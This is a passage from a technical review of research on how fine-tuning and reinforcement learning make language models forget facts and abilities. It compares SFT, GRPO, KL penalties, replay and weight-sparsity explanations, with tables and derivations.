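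Averaging has worked less well elsewhere. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) merged three open models with the checkpoints they came from. Even a small share of the earlier weights made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B worse and OpenThinker3-7B much worse. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but still forgot some things. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the weights had moved further apart than in most earlier work on merging. Averaging weights makes little sense if the two sets no longer represent things in similar ways.

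### Teaching facts the model did not know

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning damages factual knowledge comes from training models on facts they did not know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of such facts in a set of fine-tuning questions. The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than examples that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, its wrong answers to other questions increased linearly. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces this effect and cites studies that found similar effects in long answers and in ordinary instruction data.

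Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for the view that fine-tuning mainly brings out stored knowledge. But their result also supports the erosion view, because the model got some questions wrong that it could previously answer.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separated the effect of new facts from that of fine-tuning itself. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B each question 20 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts from Wikipedia and tested it on other known facts.

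Accuracy on those other facts reached 93% in the first one or two passes through the training data, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues left those facts out, accuracy ended at 96%. The damage in this experiment therefore came from learning new facts, not from imitating answers.

One common explanation is that training on new facts teaches a model to guess when it hasn't learned the answer. Another is that new facts use up the model's limited storage. Kaplan and colleagues argue for a third, that new facts interfere with similar old ones. To test this, they taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", while others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

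The model learned both the realistic names and the random codes perfectly. Learning a million realistic names reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the random codes never reduced it by more than 4. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for names partly replaced by code, and 10.3 for fully realistic names. Accuracy fell more when the names' internal representations were more similar to those of real cities before training.

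They describe this mathematically by treating the model as a memory in which each subject has a vector $k$, called its key, and each answer has a vector $u$. Training on a new subject with answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject by about

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar{u}\rangle\;\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes "Greece" a more likely answer for Milan, whose key is similar, but a random code has little effect on Milan. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites related evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

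This is strong evidence against a simple storage limit, since a million codes did almost no harm, but weaker evidence against the guessing explanation. A model can easily tell codes from city names, so it might learn to guess about codes without guessing about cities. Names that look more like real ones would be harder to tell apart. Kaplan and colleagues also accept that some facts may remain in the weights even if the model no longer produces them.

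Two methods reduced the damage. The first was to train only the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. The model learned the question format and kept 93% accuracy on the other known facts, but it learned almost none of the new ones. The second was to train the model for one epoch on known facts, save a copy, and then train on new facts with a KL penalty that used the copy as the reference. The model learned nearly as many new facts and lost only about 2 points from its peak instead of 15. Penalties on changes to the weights were much less effective.

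The effect was smaller with more typical training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. With ordinary SFT, its accuracy on a set of known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%, which was 7.4 points below the highest accuracy in any of their runs. With the KL penalty, accuracy rose instead to 85.2%.

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tracked how models learned individual catalogue codes for biomedical terms, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion", over 20 epochs of training. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on 800 codes from a catalogue of human symptoms and traits from 2.8% to 71.9%. The model learned a code in 2.9 epochs on average if it had produced that code at least once in 50 samples before fine-tuning, and in 11.4 epochs otherwise.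 This fits the reweighting view, since fine-tuning worked fastest where the model already gave the right answer some probability.

In a second catalogue, which covers genes and cell biology, the model knew 43 of the sampled codes before fine-tuning and got 24 of them wrong after at least one epoch. Including a code in the fine-tuning data cut the risk of the model getting it wrong by about 90%. The risk did not clearly depend on how often the model had produced the code before fine-tuning or on how common the code was in the medical literature. This suggests that fine-tuning data needs to include the facts developers want a model to keep.

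These losses may be unusually large. Catalogue codes all look alike, and Kaplan and colleagues would expect the most interference in that case. The sample is also small, and a code counted as lost even if the model got it right again in the next epoch.

### Correcting facts before post-training

If adding facts late in training does damage, developers could correct factual errors earlier. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that many of these errors come from an imbalance in the pretraining data. Suppose "brand A's shoes are red" appears in a corpus a thousand times as often as "brand B's shoes are blue". A model can achieve a low loss by ignoring the brand and predicting "red" after "shoes are". It then assigns a high probability to the false claim that brand B's shoes are red and a low probability to the true claim that they are blue.

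Liu and colleagues think post-training is the wrong time to fix this, because the model's knowledge has become more rigid and forcing in facts can cause forgetting. They instead continue pretraining the base model with two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{next}}$$

For each fact, a search finds the model's most probable wrong answers. DPO uses these as the rejected responses and the right answer as the preferred response, while the next-token loss trains the model on the correct statement.

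The table shows accuracy on PopQA, a test of facts about well-known and obscure subjects.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| DPO loss only | 9.7% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Next-token loss only | 30.0% | 38.5% | 13.4% |
| Both | 37.7% | 48.6% | 50.2% |

DPO alone made all three models worse. It can reduce its loss by making the wrong answer even less likely, without making the right one more likely. After DPO, the right answer was among Qwen3-4B's most probable answers 18.1% of the time, down from 31.6%. Preference training can therefore make correct facts harder to retrieve even when every preferred answer is true.

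The results are good evidence for using both losses, though the argument about timing is less well supported. Liu and colleagues report that base models gained more from the method than instruction-tuned ones, but this doesn't show that knowledge becoming rigid caused the difference.

### Replaying approximate pretraining data

PPO-ptx needs the original pretraining data, which most developers of open models don't release. Riemer and colleagues tested whether similar text could replace it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 instruction-following models with LoRA on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. They did this for five tasks and measured the average change on six general tests, including MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and HumanEval, which tests coding.

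For replay, they added one passage of ordinary web text for each training example. They also tried a KL penalty with the starting model as the reference. The table shows the average points lost on the general tests, with negative numbers for gains. The last column shows the average improvement on the new task, measured by the similarity of the model's outputs to reference answers.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | Gain on new task |
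|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 9.3 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 20.9 | 2.5 |
| Replay | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 2.4 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 2.7 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Replay and β = 0.001 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Replay and β = 0.01 | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

With ordinary LoRA, the 14-billion-parameter model's average fell from 68.3 to 47.4, slightly below the 1.5-billion model's score before training. Replay with a small KL penalty prevented most of the loss without reducing the gain on the new task. A larger penalty prevented nearly all of the loss but made the model learn less. Using three or seven passages per example instead of one helped only slightly more.

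Lin and colleagues had found that replay beat weight averaging only on reading comprehension, even though they replayed 400 million tokens of OpenLLaMA's actual pretraining data, four times as much as their RLHF data. They point out that 400 million tokens is about 0.03% of the pretraining corpus, so many abilities may barely appear in the replayed data. Their result is compatible with that of Riemer and colleagues, who did not compare replay with averaging.

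It is more surprising that a KL penalty worked so well here after failing in InstructGPT. Perhaps training on one narrow task changes how a model responds to almost everything, so a penalty on the training prompts can limit that change. A model that has learned to write headlines might also write something like a headline on a coding test. If so, part of the 21-point fall comes from a change in how the model responds rather than from lost knowledge, and an average over six tests can't separate the two.

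### How much released models lose

Commercial post-training uses far more varied data than these experiments. To measure its effects, Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 open models with the checkpoints they came from, on 12 public benchmarks. They tracked individual questions because a model that forgets 10 facts and learns 10 others would keep the same average score.

Lucky guesses complicate this comparison. On questions with $k$ options, if a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, the expected share of questions that go from right to wrong by luck is

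$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy. For a model that falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, this is 2%. Harmon and colleagues subtract it from the observed share.

They found low to moderate forgetting after instruction tuning in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. The models also correctly answered many mathematics questions that they had got wrong before tuning. Base models trained to reason, including QwQ-32B and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, showed a similar pattern, with larger gains in mathematics and logic but still large losses on culture. Reasoning training on small datasets, such as LIMO's, changed little in models that could already follow instructions.

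Larger models generally forgot less, the opposite of what Riemer and colleagues found. The difference may come from the training data, since Riemer and colleagues fine-tuned on a single narrow task each time. Harmon and colleagues also saw consistently high forgetting in OpenCodeReasoner models, which had trained on a narrow range of data.

Some of these apparent losses come from answers given in the wrong format. Some models trained on code answered multiple-choice questions with a number from the options instead of the letter the test required, and others put their answers inside Python programs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct seemed to forget a great deal across many subjects, but on inspection it was mostly ignoring the prompt and sometimes producing random text in several languages. Apparent gains can be misleading for the same reason, because a base model may know an answer but fail to give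 it in the required form. Harmon and colleagues tried to limit this problem by showing base models examples of the format.

Random variation may also inflate their estimates. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so the same model can answer a question differently each time. If a model has a 70% chance of getting each question right both before and after training, about 21% of questions will go from right to wrong even though its ability hasn't changed. For four-option questions, the correction for guessing removes only 3 of those 21 points. Real models answer many questions much more consistently than this. Testing each unchanged model twice would measure how much of the reported forgetting is noise.

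Multiple-choice tests also make recall easier, because the right answer is on the page. Liu and colleagues report a harder comparison for Qwen3-4B. The base model answered 13.1% of PopQA questions correctly, while the instruction-tuned version answered 10.7%, apparently on the same test. The right answer was among the base model's most probable continuations for 31.6% of questions, and among the tuned model's for 24.1%. This suggests a modest decline in access to obscure facts, although a test that asks a model to continue a text favours the base model.

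## Whether distance from the base model explains forgetting

Models that stay close to their starting distribution during fine-tuning usually forget less, but distance explains only part of the difference in forgetting. The evidence for this relationship is strongest in a toy task with images. The relationship is weaker in language models, and in some experiments the model that moved further forgot less.

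Most of these experiments start from models already trained to follow instructions, so distance here means distance from that starting model. Some of the abilities the models could forget therefore come from earlier fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

### Comparing methods at equal skill

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on one new task at a time: maths problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They used either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs had a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the maths solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry answers, and they kept only responses with the right final answer. They measured forgetting as the fall in scores on HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

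Models forget more when developers train them harder with either method, so comparing one run of each would prove little. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on the new task rose while scores on the old tests barely changed. SFT reached similar accuracy only when the old scores fell a lot. The contrast was sharpest in maths, where even small gains from SFT came with large losses. A 7-billion-parameter robot-control model showed the same pattern when it was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

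They also checked whether the losses only reflected a change in answer format. They fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to models with similar accuracy on the new task and compared their internal representations with those of the starting model. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the reinforcement-trained model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, so SFT had changed how the model represented text unrelated to the new task.

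### The digit experiment

Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem. They trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. The network had to name each clothing item, but for digits any label of the right parity counted as correct, so any odd digit was a right answer for a picture of a 7. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it got at classifying clothing.

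The digit task has many equally good solutions, as most writing tasks do. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity. One SFT version used training labels of 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, while another used either 0 or 4 for even digits and either 1 or 5 for odd ones, picked at random.

On the digit task, the results of all the methods fell on one curve when forgetting was plotted against forward KL. For each measure of change, the table shows the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explained.

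| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(start‖tuned) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, KL(tuned‖start) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

In the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

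Harder training increases both KL and forgetting, which could produce a correlation even if neither caused the other. But harder training also moves the weights further, and weight changes predicted forgetting much less well than KL did. A better test is to change the distance while keeping the training method the same. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep the network as close as possible to its starting distribution, and ran SFT on those. The resulting network forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. When they ran SFT on labels produced by a reinforcement-trained network, the new network forgot about as much as that one had, which suggests that the labels mattered more than the algorithm in this experiment.

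The three-answer example shows how much the choice of labels can matter. The starting model gives the wrong answer, A, with probability 0.70 and the two right answers, B and C, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.05. Each kind of training below produces a model that is always right.

| Training | Final A, B, C | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting towards right answers | 0, 0.83, 0.17 | ln(1/0.30) ≈ 1.20 |
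| SFT on labels with B and C in a 5:1 ratio | 0, 0.83, 0.17 | 1.20 |
| SFT on labels that always pick B | 0, 1, 0 | ln(1/0.25) ≈ 1.39 |
| SFT on labels that always pick C | 0, 0, 1 | ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.00 |

A person who writes the demonstrations has no way of knowing that the model prefers B, and may well write C.

Forward KL is harder to interpret here. It is infinite for all four tuned models, because they never give A and the starting model often did. If they instead gave A with probability 0.001, and the one trained on C also gave B with probability 0.001, forward KL would be about 4.2 nats for the reweighted model and 5.8 for the one trained on C. Suppressing A, which was the purpose of the training, contributes 4.6 nats in both cases. Because correcting a mistake increases forward KL, it is a sensible predictor of forgetting only when the models being compared are about equally accurate.

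### On-policy data and negative examples

Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods to find out whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because of its on-policy responses or because of its negative examples (bad responses that training makes less likely).

| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current model's own responses | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
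| Fixed responses from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE gives correct answers a weight of 1 and ignores wrong ones, so it amounts to SFT on correct answers the model has just produced. SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO but without a reference model. On both forgetting and KL, 1–0 REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. Forgetting and KL therefore depended on where the responses came from rather than on the use of negative examples.

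Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with a theorem, which starts from a fact about filtering. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over responses and $S$ the set of right ones. If we sample from $p$ and throw away the wrong responses, the rest follow $p(\cdot \mid S)$, the model's own distribution given that the answer is right. For any distribution $q$ that only produces right answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \ln p(S)$$

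The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the filtered distribution is the closest to $p$ of all distributions that are always right. A policy-gradient step with a 0-or-1 reward moves the model towards this filtered distribution. If training repeatedly filters the model's samples and refits the model to what remains, the theorem states that it converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

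where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $P^*$ is the set of distributions that are always right, and $\Pi$ is the set of distributions the model can represent. There is no KL penalty anywhere in this argument.

The proof requires a finite set of responses, a 0-or-1 reward, and a $\Pi$ that forms an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class of distributions. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form one. The proof also requires every distribution in $\Pi$ to give every response some probability, and at least one distribution to produce only correct responses. Both conditions can't hold if any response is wrong, so the result makes sense only as a statement about a limit.

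The theorem also requires each refit to be nearly complete, with errors that add up to a finite total, whereas real training takes small gradient steps. If we apply the exact policy gradient to the three answers' scores, B's score rises faster than C's because the model produces B more often. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, B is about 60 times as likely as C, up from 5 times. The reverse KL is then 1.26 nats, compared with 1.14 for the closest distribution with that accuracy. If training went on forever, the model would give only B and the reverse KL would end at 1.39 nats, which is above the minimum but far below 3.00. The theorem's exact conclusion therefore fails in this simple case, but reinforcement learning still builds on right answers the model already favours.

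*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a theoretical study of a simple linear classifier. It shows that SFT can cause forgetting even when every demonstration is correct, because the model also learns arbitrary preferences among correct answers, and these shift its decisions on earlier tasks. Exact policy gradients avoid this forgetting if the model starts with no such preferences.

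Neither result explains why a model that has moved far from the base model on chemistry questions should get worse at coding. The theorem covers only the training task. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, in the digit experiment, training steps that changed KL more also tended to point in directions that increased the clothing loss, but they say they cannot explain the mechanism.

### An explanation from distributions with several peaks

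Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but they explain it differently. They trained Llama and Qwen instruction-following models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, then tested each model on the other two tasks as well as on competition mathematics and two safety tests. The table shows the results for the larger models in percentage points, with gains shown as negative losses.

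| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

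Some of the drops in performance are probably changes in behaviour rather than lost knowledge, as with the models fine-tuned to write headlines. After SFT on Countdown, for example, Llama's win rate against GPT-4 in a chat test fell from 41.6% to zero.

The KL in this explanation measures distance to the training target, not to the starting model. SFT minimises the forward KL, which heavily penalises a model for missing any part of the target, while reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL, which lets the model cover one peak of the target and miss another. One might therefore expect reinforcement learning to cause more forgetting, because the model can lose the peak that represents old knowledge.

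Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves. The target had one peak for old knowledge and one for the new task, and training continued until the model's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9. When the model was a single bell curve, the SFT objective caused less forgetting, as expected. Overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 under SFT and by 0.70 under the reinforcement-learning objective. When the model had two peaks, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. It moved the spare peak onto the new task and left the old one almost unchanged, while SFT took probability from the old peak to cover the new task, which reduced overlap with the old peak by 0.12. Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting if the new task lay far from the model's spare peak.

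The simulation shows that the usual intuition about the two directions of KL can be wrong, but it is only a loose analogy for a language model. In the simulation, old and new knowledge share a single total of probability, so one can gain only if the other loses. In a language model, the probabilities add up to one separately for each prompt, so making an answer to a Countdown puzzle more likely doesn't directly make the answer to a history question less likely. Any forgetting has to happen through changes to the shared weights, which the simulation leaves out.

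Chen and colleagues' other experiments are better evidence. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. A plain version of REINFORCE, without GRPO's advantage estimates, learned less but forgot little in most cases. SFT on correct answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. SFT on new answers, which the model wrote at the start of each epoch, matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. The answers apparently need to be fairly recent, but the model doesn't have to write new ones at every step.

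### Cases that distance does not explain

Chen and colleagues also tested whether forward KL from the starting model predicts forgetting. The correlation across their models, methods and tasks was 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. GRPO had both the smallest KL and the smallest losses, but a smaller KL did not always come with a smaller loss. Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost 14.0 points after SFT on its own answers to MMLU questions, with a KL of only 3.0. After GRPO on Countdown, it lost 0.9 points with a KL of 34.9.

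Part of this may come from answer length, since KL over a whole response adds up token by token. But length can't explain the differences within one task. On Countdown, Qwen ended up slightly closer to its starting point after SFT on the larger model's answers than after SFT on its own (847 nats against 896), but it lost more points (29.5 against 19.5).

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment, using another measure of distance, in which an SFT run and an on-policy run moved almost exactly as far from the base model as each other. The SFT model kept 83% of its earlier performance, and the on-policy model kept 95%.

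If distance from the base model causes forgetting, penalizing distance should prevent it, but the penalty works only sometimes. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested such a penalty while teaching models the contents of 5,000 invented news passages. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on hard maths problems fell from 37.2% to 23.9% without the penalty and only to 36.2% with it. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the score fell from 49.9% to 24.5% without the penalty and to 27.6% with it. On two broad tests of reasoning and knowledge, the 7-billion model lost less than 5 points. The paper suggests that mathematics, coding and instruction following suffered most because models acquire them largely in post-training, and abilities acquired then are more fragile than those from pretraining. Some of what researchers call forgetting would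 then be the loss of earlier fine-tuning.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions using either SFT or reinforcement learning. They searched for each model's "circuit", the set of attention heads (the units within each attention layer) that determine its answers. The starting model's circuit had 297 heads, about 52% of the total. The SFT model's circuit included about 52% of those 297, and the reinforcement-trained model's included about 68%. The reinforcement-trained model also did better on earlier abilities than the SFT model, even though its outputs had moved further from the starting model's in KL.

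Several problems with the comparison weaken this apparent counterexample. Rojas Nunez and colleagues trained the reinforcement-learning model from the SFT model, so it had been through both methods. They defined KL on the tests of old abilities, while Shenfeld and colleagues' claim concerns KL on the new task. They give no KL values and studied only one model. The circuits come from chemistry questions, so they don't directly show what happened to the mechanisms behind older skills.

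The overlap figures should also be compared with chance. The SFT model's circuit contained about 46% of all heads, so a random set of that size would include about 46% of the original circuit. The observed overlap of 52% is barely higher. The reinforcement-trained model's 68% is well above the 51% expected by chance. SFT may have reorganised the circuit almost completely, or the search may find a different set of heads each time. Running the search twice on the unchanged model would help distinguish between these explanations.

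### Selective updates and learning rates

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao et al., 2025) proposes that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT because it updates the model selectively. GRPO makes no update when every sampled answer gets the same reward, so it skips questions the model always gets right and those far beyond its ability. SFT still trains the model towards the given answer in both cases.

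Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which handles images as well as text, on seven tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy was an average of 10.4 points below each task's best level with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Removing the KL penalty hardly affected accuracy on the seven tasks, but training became unstable and they had to restart it from earlier checkpoints. They describe their explanation as empirical and not formally proven.

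Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both regard their own results as evidence against this account, because simpler algorithms without GRPO's advantage estimates also forgot little. But with a reward of 0 or 1, plain REINFORCE also makes no update when every answer is wrong, and its updates cancel out on average when every answer is right, which weakens their argument. The SFT runs on the model's own answers are stronger evidence against the account, because they excluded every problem the model had failed to solve and still caused severe forgetting. Skipping problems that are too hard therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may help that reinforcement learning stops changing the model once it has learned an answer.

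The learning rate may be a simpler explanation. Lai and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001 for SFT and 0.000001 for reinforcement learning. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the forgetting attributed to SFT comes from settings like these. They repeated experiments from both groups that credit on-policy data. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT scored 1.0 point lower on the new task and 9.3 points higher on old abilities. Chen and colleagues had seen the worst forgetting with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. With well-chosen settings, SFT matched GRPO's gain in that case with essentially no loss elsewhere.

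Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but SFT then failed to learn the new task well enough, even with more epochs. Joshi and colleagues also changed the batch size, which may explain why their results differed. Smaller batches mean more updates per epoch, so a model's weights can still change enough even when each update is small.

On-policy training didn't guarantee retention either. Joshi and colleagues tested a method in which the model writes its own answer and learns from a copy of itself that can see the demonstration. With aggressive settings, this method also made the model lose old abilities for small gains on the new task, but it tolerated a wider range of settings than SFT.

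These results seriously weaken the claim that on-policy data is necessary for retention. They weaken the claim about distance less, because a lower learning rate probably also keeps the model closer to its starting point. Most plausibly, on-policy data is one reliable way to keep changes small, and careful SFT is another. Joshi and colleagues found similar results when a model learned science and then tool use. With gentler settings for the second task, the model trained with SFT kept its science score about as well as the one trained with the on-policy method.

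### Whether reinforcement learning changes only a few weights

Another explanation is that reinforcement learning leaves most of the network's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from a base model for about 8,000 steps, had 86% of its weights unchanged. If knowledge is stored in the weights, this would be an appealing explanation for why it survives.

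However, the pattern depends on the number format used to store the weights. All of these models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.000001 to a weight stored as 0.02 leaves it unchanged. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically but no longer had unchanged weights. Reinforcement learning had been changing nearly all the weights by very small amounts.

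Training programs often keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small updates accumulate, and round it to bfloat16 to run the model. *Draw Once* (2026) explains that if a weight starts at a bfloat16 value, its rounded version doesn't change until the accumulated updates exceed half the gap to the next value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that over 99.4% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next in such a run, even though the 32-bit copy kept accumulating small updates.

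Reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged than SFT does. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted any change below 0.00001 as no change, which *The Path Not Taken* (2025) criticises as unreliable because the gap between bfloat16 values depends on the size of the weight. With a better test, it found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT between 0.6% and 18.8%. SFT therefore changes many more weights by enough to survive rounding, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning selects only a few relevant weights to change.

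Mukherjee and colleagues also trained only the weights that had changed, freezing the rest. The resulting models performed as well as fully trained ones and had nearly the same weights. But the frozen weights had shown no net change in the original run, so freezing them should make little difference.

Their other experiments support the on-policy account. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's own outputs left only about 7% unchanged. Responses to which a model already assigns high probability seem to need only small updates, regardless of the training algorithm. But the size of the weight changes was a poor predictor of forgetting in the digit experiment, so small updates can't be the full explanation.

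### Larger models and longer training

The evidence on model size is mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated SFT on the chemistry questions with Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models started with better general abilities, but models of every size still lost substantial general ability when trained to high accuracy on chemistry.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that larger models did forget less. They safety-trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K with many settings. Rewards for safety and helpfulness fell as KL from the safety-trained model grew, which supports the link between distance and forgetting. At a KL of around 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness dropped sharply in all the models. The two groups measured different abilities,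 and newly learned safety behaviour may be easier to lose than skills from pretraining.

Model size may also affect whether on-policy training prevents forgetting. In robot-control models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that combining reinforcement learning with a large pretrained model and LoRA avoided severe forgetting, and that removing any one of the three brought it back.

Leading commercial models have far more parameters than the models in these experiments, and they go through much longer reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once. Varied training data might protect old abilities, but longer training gives a model more time to drift from its base model, and forgetting can also occur within a reinforcement-learning run. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the link between KL and forgetting holds at that scale.

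The tests of old abilities also provide little evidence about obscure facts. Most of them measure skills such as coding and following instructions, and MMLU, the main test of knowledge, is multiple-choice. The standard comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning could therefore miss a decline in how well a model recalls rare facts unaided.

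## Whether missing facts are erased or hard to reach

When a language model gets a factual question wrong, its weights often still hold the answer, and some prompts and some kinds of training can bring it out. The evidence is clearest for invented facts, because researchers control all of the model's training data about them. For real facts, the usual tests can count a good guess as a stored fact or miss one that is stored.

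### Asking the same question many times

The simplest test is to sample many answers from a model to the same question. The share of right answers is the fact's accessibility.

Finding no correct answers in 128 samples does not prove that the model lacks the fact. A model that gives the right answer on 1% of attempts will miss it in all 128 samples about 28% of the time. A few correct answers don't prove much either, because a model that knows nothing about Chad and picks at random from 200 capitals has a 47% chance of naming N'Djamena at least once in 128 attempts. Sampling therefore measures how easily the model produces an answer, but provides little evidence about why.

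### Reading the answer from activations

A model might represent the right answer internally and still output a different one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* by asking three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on subjects such as authors and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it was not among them. They defined knowledge of a fact, $K$, as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scores higher.

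The score can come from the model's output probabilities, from asking the model whether an answer is true, or from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's activations. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus with a name similar to a BMW engine's. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. The two right answers and four wrong ones formed eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The output probabilities scored the right answer higher in three pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

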